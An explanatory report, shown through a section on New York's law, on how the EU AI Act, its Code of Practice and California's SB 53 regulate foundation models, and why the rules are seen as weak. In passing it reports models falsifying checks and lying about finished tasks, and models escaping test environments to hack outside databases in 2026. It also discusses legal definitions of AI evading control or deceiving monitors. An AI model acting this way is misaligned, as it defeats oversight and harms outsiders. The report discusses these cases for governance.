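# How the development and release of foundation models is regulated, and why the regulation is considered weak

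## What is a foundation model, and where in its making could the law step in?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that learns from very broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Foundation models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding assistants, and software agents that carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones, called frontier models. Governments have been writing rules for these companies since about 2023, and many scholars and officials think the rules are weak. Judging that criticism requires knowing roughly how a company makes a model, because a rule has to apply to something the company does.

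Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) to name models that are deliberately incomplete. They found "language model" too narrow, and "general-purpose model" left out the need for adaptation. They chose "foundation" because such a model is of little use by itself but other people build on it, and because any flaw in it passes to every product adapted from it.

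The older, narrow kind of AI model learns from data about one field and works only in that field. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a model that might drive a car or diagnose disease, but not both. By contrast, GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, could passably do many tasks that nobody had trained it for if the user described the task in words.

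A road agency can test a self-driving car on roads because it knows what the car is for, but nobody can list everything people will do with a foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues noted that a specific system with specific users is much easier to reason about. Lawmakers therefore need a definition that does not depend on use. In the European Union, where the legal term is "general-purpose AI model", the European Commission looks at whether a model can generate language, images or video and whether its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations.

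### From training run to release

Developing a foundation model starts with a large training run. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words, on chips that developers generally rent from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Engineers choose the data and the overall design, but they don't set the weights by hand, and no one can tell what the model can do by reading them. The risk at this stage is that the model gains a dangerous ability that no one planned and that the developer discovers only afterwards. A law could require companies to notify an authority and assess the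 risks before starting a run above a certain size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests risk assessments at that point.

The resulting baseline model can only continue text, so developers enhance it. They fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a problem with a checkable answer and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right answer. Ramakrishnan credits this kind of reinforcement learning with most of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. Developers can also let the model reason for longer before it answers (inference scaling) or surround it with software that gives it tools such as a web browser (scaffolding).

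Training that rewards a model for success can also reward cheating that looks like success. Companies told METR, an independent evaluation group, about models that had falsified their checks and lied to users about finishing a task. In a report that Ramakrishnan quotes, METR attributed this behavior to the training incentives. A law could require new tests after each substantial change to a model.

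Defining a substantial modification is hard, because customers and strangers modify models too. Under EU rules, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, whoever modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1 percent. But fine-tuning that uses little computing can remove a model's safeguards, so a one-third threshold will miss many of the changes that would worry a safety regulator.

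Next, the company uses the model internally, mostly for AI research but also to test and monitor other models. The public rarely sees this stage. The risk is that a model with broad access to company systems does something nobody told it to do and harms outsiders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. A rule that takes effect at sale or public release comes too late to prevent this kind of accident. The law would have to apply earlier, for example by requiring companies to monitor what their models do internally and report to an authority on how they contain them.

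The last stage is release, which companies handle in different ways. In a closed release, people use the model through a website or a programming interface and never get the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse, cut off users and fix faults. This protection is imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. In a staged release, some people get access before others. In 2026, Anthropic released a powerful model first to selected parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure. Early access can give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

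With open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Any release carries a risk of misuse, but the developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people misuse it. Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers often cannot study a model's inner workings without them, and free downloads may reduce the dominance of a few large companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open-weight model in October 2026 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, safeguards on a closed model can restrict access to cyber capabilities like its own for about half a year before someone can download an equivalent. A law could require outsiders to test a model before release and include a power to make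 the company wait, which for open weights is useful only before the weights are published.

### Before the harm, after it, or by promise

Ex ante rules, such as a driving test, apply before harm occurs. They can require testing, disclosure, a license or official approval. Ex post liability applies afterwards, through damages or penalties, as in a lawsuit after a car crash. Voluntary commitments are a company's own promises. In 2023, for example, several developers promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including help with weapons. A company can usually drop such a promise unless another law makes it binding.

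The categories blur. The prospect of damages makes companies more careful in advance, although Ramakrishnan argues that it also gives them a reason not to look too hard for risks. And an ex ante rule can be nearly empty. Five questions get closer to the strength of a rule than its category does:

1. Whom does it cover? A rule may reach certain companies, models above a certain size, or certain uses, and every definition leaves someone out.
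2. Must anything happen before release? It might be a test, a filing or a waiting period, or there might be nothing.
3. Who checks? The company may check itself, or pay an auditor, or face a government with engineers of its own.
4. Who can stop a release? A power to fine a company next year is different from a power to say no today.
5. What does a breach cost? The size of the fine matters in relation to the company's revenue, and so does the chance that anyone will impose it.

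A hypothetical statute might require developers of large models to publish a safety plan and follow it, and fine those that don't. This would be ex ante regulation, but the company would write the plan and check its own compliance, and nobody could delay a release. If the fine were small compared with a week's revenue, the company might treat it as a cost of doing business.

### How lawmakers measure a model

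On the question of whom to cover, lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and the main US state laws start at 10^26. In guidelines on the EU rules, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation for large language models of the usual dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every step:

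operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the work per token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its guess, and in about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. So a model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

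That is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. To reach 10^26 on the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates the same 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. It inferred that figure from benchmark scores and marks it as imprecise.

Developers may instead estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. If Nvidia H100 chips run at half their peak speed, 10,000 of them would take about twelve weeks to train the example model. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent in either direction. An error that size could not change whether a model at 3.6 × 10^25 operations is above the 10^25 threshold, but it could for a model at 9 × 10^24.

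Using compute to decide which models to regulate has practical advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, that developers can estimate it before building a model, and that data center operators may be able to verify it. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists. A high compute threshold also spares small firms, since few companies can afford such large training runs.

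Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, though, and a fixed threshold can cover too few models or too many. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires; Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put the gain in efficiency at around 400 percent a year. A model below the threshold may therefore do what only a model above it could do not long before. Training runs are also growing, so the threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. No single number solves both problems, because raising the threshold to exclude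 ordinary models means missing more of the small and capable ones.

The existing thresholds also don't count inference, the computing a model uses when it answers, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length and samples many answers. Those numbers are not based on measurements, but something similar has already happened. According to Ball, many thresholds set before reasoning models arrived would not have covered those models, though they were plainly at the frontier.

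Distillation opens another gap. A developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger model, and the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger one. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that the threshold approach works only if models below the threshold stay harmless. Each of these developments makes that less likely. Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

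Researchers have not agreed on a remedy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some defend compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and some would combine them with closer measures of risk. Ball would regulate the company as a whole, including all its models and internal practices, rather than each model separately. Ansari would keep the threshold as a first screen and add rules for what happens after training. That limited role seems right for a threshold, because regulators can use it to decide where to look before there is anything to test, but they still have to investigate afterward.

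### Ramakrishnan's description of the law

Ramakrishnan writes that the development and release of foundation models is currently subject to "anemic ex ante regulation". Until that changes, Ramakrishnan expects the frontier to be governed largely by tort law, under which injured people sue whoever wrongfully hurt them. An earlier version of the abstract, from June 2026, referred to anemic formal regulation and "haphazard ex ante governance", and the published article still uses both adjectives. These are separate criticisms, because rules can be strong but patchy, or uniformly weak. Ramakrishnan notes that regulation is heavier for certain narrow models, such as those in medical devices and self-driving cars, and for foundation models in the EU, though its effect there is uncertain. The claim therefore applies most strongly to the United States. It can be checked by examining what the rules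 require a developer to do before release and who could make the developer stop.

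## What does the European Union require of companies that build general-purpose models?

The EU adopted its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in 2024. Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A foundation model has no fixed use, so lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter began to apply on August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office and has been able to fine companies since August 2, 2026.

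Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep detailed records. Companies with the most powerful models must also look for large-scale risks and reduce them. No company needs permission to release a model.

### What every provider has to do

The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or pays someone else to, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An American or Chinese company counts if it offers its model to Europeans. Article 53 of the Act gives providers four main duties:

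- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for following EU copyright law, which allows rights holders to refuse the use of their work for text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content they trained the model on, using the AI Office's template.

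A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission expects the technical file to cover the model's architecture, its data, and the computing power and energy used to train it.

These duties concern records and disclosure, and a company could meet all of them with a dangerous model. The Act requires companies to publish only one of the four documents, the training-data summary. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none, according to Euractiv's August 2026 report on the first enforcement steps, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

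Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. They do not have to prepare the technical file, supply information to downstream companies or appoint an EU representative if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission adds the condition that they may not charge for the model. The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very powerful open-weight model has the same duties as the developer of a comparable closed model.

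Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This extra time matters less for the leading developers, because they have replaced their best models several times since 2025, and each new model has to comply from the day it enters the market.

### The extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act has a second set of duties for models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products people build on the models.

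Models above the 10^25 threshold fall into this group by default. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and companies have no duty to report models below the threshold.

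A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can fall due before training ends. The company may argue that its model is not among the most advanced or poses no systemic risk for some other reason, but the extra duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees. The Commission must also publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

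Article 55 also requires the company to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and it must protect the model and the machines that hold it so that nobody steals the weights.

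The risks that concern the Commission include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 requires companies to mitigate such risks, but it doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough or set a level of risk at which a model is too dangerous to release.

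The incident duty depends on a definition elsewhere in the Act, in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
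- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list covers only harms that have already happened. If a model got out of its test environment and engineers shut it down before it damaged anything, a safety regulator would badly want to know, but the definition doesn't clearly cover that case. It is also debatable whether a break-in at another company's database counts as serious harm to property.

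### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 addresses catastrophic risk only briefly. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework explaining how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks. The company must define risk tiers in the framework in advance, based on model abilities it can measure, and state which tiers it will accept. It then tests each model against these tiers. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

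Signatories also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators. They are exempt in some cases, for instance when a model is no riskier than one the company has already shown to be safe, or when the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. By the time it releases a model, the company is due to send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to fifteen business days later, so the AI Office may not receive the full report until after the public has the model.

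The Code is also more specific about reporting incidents. A first report is due within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for the other harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

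This is much more than the law itself specifies, but the company still sets its own limits. It chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. Unlike with a purely private safety policy, a public authority receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has signed no part of the Code.

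A company has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the Code. A signatory may rely on the Code to show that it complies until European standards bodies publish a "harmonised standard". Only such a standard creates a legal presumption that a company complies. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

In practice, signing changes how the Commission treats a company. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites Commission guidelines under which signatories get more trust, while other companies can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. Signatories also had a year of leniency, until August 2026, during which the AI Office treated those that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Meta, which refused to sign, can therefore expect more paperwork,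 and it must still meet every obligation in Article 55.

### Does the Act cover training and internal use?

The duties depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time, by download, through a programming interface or inside an app. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also excludes them from the Act's scope. On a plain reading, a company that trains a huge model and uses it only for internal research has very few duties under the Act.

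Parts of the Act also apply to the period before a model is released. The notification duty can begin during training, and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The research exclusion doesn't exempt a company from complying once the model goes on the market, according to Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes. A company can therefore release a model and find that it should have started assessing risks months earlier.

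The rules are harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. The Commission treats such a model as placed on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that helps run a company's public chatbot could therefore count as placed on the market.

The Commission may apply the rules to the most powerful models even when a company uses them only internally. Its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes but says that models with systemic risk don't qualify. However, that passage is about a provider that builds the model into its own AI system and puts the system into service. It is much less clear that the passage covers a model that engineers are only testing.

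Whether the AI Act covers models during testing matters for its first real enforcement case. In October 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer in which models hacked outside organizations during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called it an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

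Much probably depends on which model was involved. The exclusion covers models "before" they reach the market, so it is a weak defense for a company testing a model it already sold in Europe. The lawyers' argument is much better for an unreleased prototype, and strongest for one the company never releases. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the matter, since they aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it hasn't yet had a case.

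Under this chapter, a company does not need approval to release a model. It notifies the Commission, does its own assessment, prepares its documents and releases the model when it chooses, without having to wait for a reply. The EU requires prior approval for new medicines, so its choice not to require it for AI models does not reflect a general reluctance to license products.

### What the AI Office can do to a company

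Enforcement can begin with a request for documents and information under Article 91. The request must give its legal basis, a deadline and the possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company can answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they submit.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states are represented. It can then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Testing the model directly is a stronger power than reading the company's own test results, because the testers can look for things the company didn't report.

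Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. As Christoph explains, a company may also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The EU can stop a model, but mainly after its release. Withdrawing a closed model after a month of use prevents further harm through the company's own service, but withdrawing an open-weight model prevents much less harm once people have downloaded it.

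Fines are at most 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros, so a small company could face a fine far above 3 percent of its sales. Under Article 101, the same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for those cases, of 1 percent or 7.5 million euros, but the article doesn't contain one. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

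Christoph puts a 3 percent fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than 9 billion euros, which is about eleven days of sales. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows up to 6 percent. If a company expected to gain more than eleven days' revenue by releasing a model before its rivals, even the certainty of the maximum 3 percent fine might not deter it. The power to take the model off the market would probably worry it more.

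### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission planned to begin with talks rather than penalties. In a statement on its new powers, it called "technical compliance dialogues" with companies "a first tool of choice". In these talks, officials go through a company's practices and press it to improve them. The AI Office had been holding them since 2025, and the Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It would use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

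The AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

The European Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they follow the copyright rules. Euractiv reported that these companies had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. The Commission sent separate security requests only to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the recipients but told Euractiv that other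 providers had already been in close dialogue with the Commission.

If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one either. Both steps take time, so a fine doesn't come straight away.

The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were more pointed. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarizes. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

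On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. By December 6, 2026, it had not announced any formal proceedings or fines under this chapter.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the regulator is timid. Under the Digital Services Act, as Christoph points out, the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The record does show that the AI Office will ask hard questions soon after an incident, but it had not yet publicly ordered any company to change or delay a model.

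### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. These teams are small for the job. If the forecast of 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028 is right, the present safety team would have about three to eight models per person, and each model may come with a long technical report.

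The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, may have added to the AI Office's other work. The Commission's proposal for the package made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Christoph warned in May that this would worsen the staff shortage. The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It left the duties of model providers and the AI Office's new powers in place, as the law firm WSGR confirmed in August.

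Model developers give downstream companies information partly to help those companies meet their own duties under the Act. Because of the delay, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model won't have most of those duties until the end of 2027, so it has less reason to insist on good documentation from the developer now.

Christoph calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and adds that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that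 by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement.

In response to concerns about staffing, the Commission has proposed 38 more posts so that the AI Office can "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, described them as a new team that would begin monitoring companies, but according to Soares, the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, through which it could learn things that a company's own report leaves out. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU insists that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat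 of massive fines or even bans.

Critics mostly accept the powers the AI Office has on paper, but they worry about whether it can check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk described in November, Pour Demain and two other organizations, with researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. Thirty-eight more people would help with that, but only if enough of them can run the tests themselves.

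## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

Three US states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models: California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026. Only California's law was in force at the end of 2026, because the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report certain dangerous incidents to the state. None lets an official stop a release. New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California, which adopted it after a stricter bill failed.

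### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the stricter bill, SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft, and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

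SB 1047 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. A court could have applied that standard regardless of the developer's own plan. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training ($10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing), or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

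Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky.

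The first objection is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. That bill, also by Wiener, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main change was in what developers had to do. After the veto, Newsom had convened a group of experts, whose work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", and SB 53 put its recommendations into law. An analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

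### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

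SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, whereas the EU's rules apply when a model is placed on the market. SB 53 therefore covers a company that trains a frontier model and uses it only internally, while it is uncertain how the EU's rules treat unreleased models. SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. It doesn't cover a company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model, because the definition depends on how much computing the company itself has used or intends to use.

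### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

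SB 53 lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. For example, a developer could arguably cover the topic of outside evaluators by writing that it seldom uses them. But once a developer publishes its framework, the state can penalize it for not following it, which the state could not do with a purely voluntary policy. Developers therefore have a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to little in them.

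A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification. On a plain reading, a developer could relax one of its own rules, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later.

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.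 Developers may publish the report at the same time as the model, so the law doesn't give outsiders time to read it and object before release.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. In the documents it publishes, a company may black out trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

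The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

### Which dangers count

SB 53 deals only with very large disasters. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a significant part in causing "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

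- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Because of the single-incident rule, a chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate suicides would not meet the definition.

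The duty to report depends on a second term, "critical safety incident". It has four branches:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that deceives its developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" placed on it, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

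A frontier developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Under SB 53, only the branch on deception covers near misses. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report a serious breach like this. If a model helped someone poison ten people, the developer probably wouldn't have to report that to California either, because the law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people. The injury requirement also affects whether developers had to report the hacking incidents of 2026.

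### Whistleblowers and penalties

A developer's employees may be the state's best source of information, since outsiders see so little of what happens inside the company. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

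SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may well not be covered. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. Employees outside the safety teams lack protection when they report a danger that breaks no law.

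A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest company subject to the penalty has $500 million in annual revenue and takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could face a fine of 15 million euros.

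SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but it sets no civil penalty if they don't, because its penalty clause doesn't mention them.

### How New York and Illinois differ from California

New York's legislature, like California's, first passed a stricter bill. The RAISE Act, as approved in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to amend the Act, and on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced its text with one close to California's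 law. The final law lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

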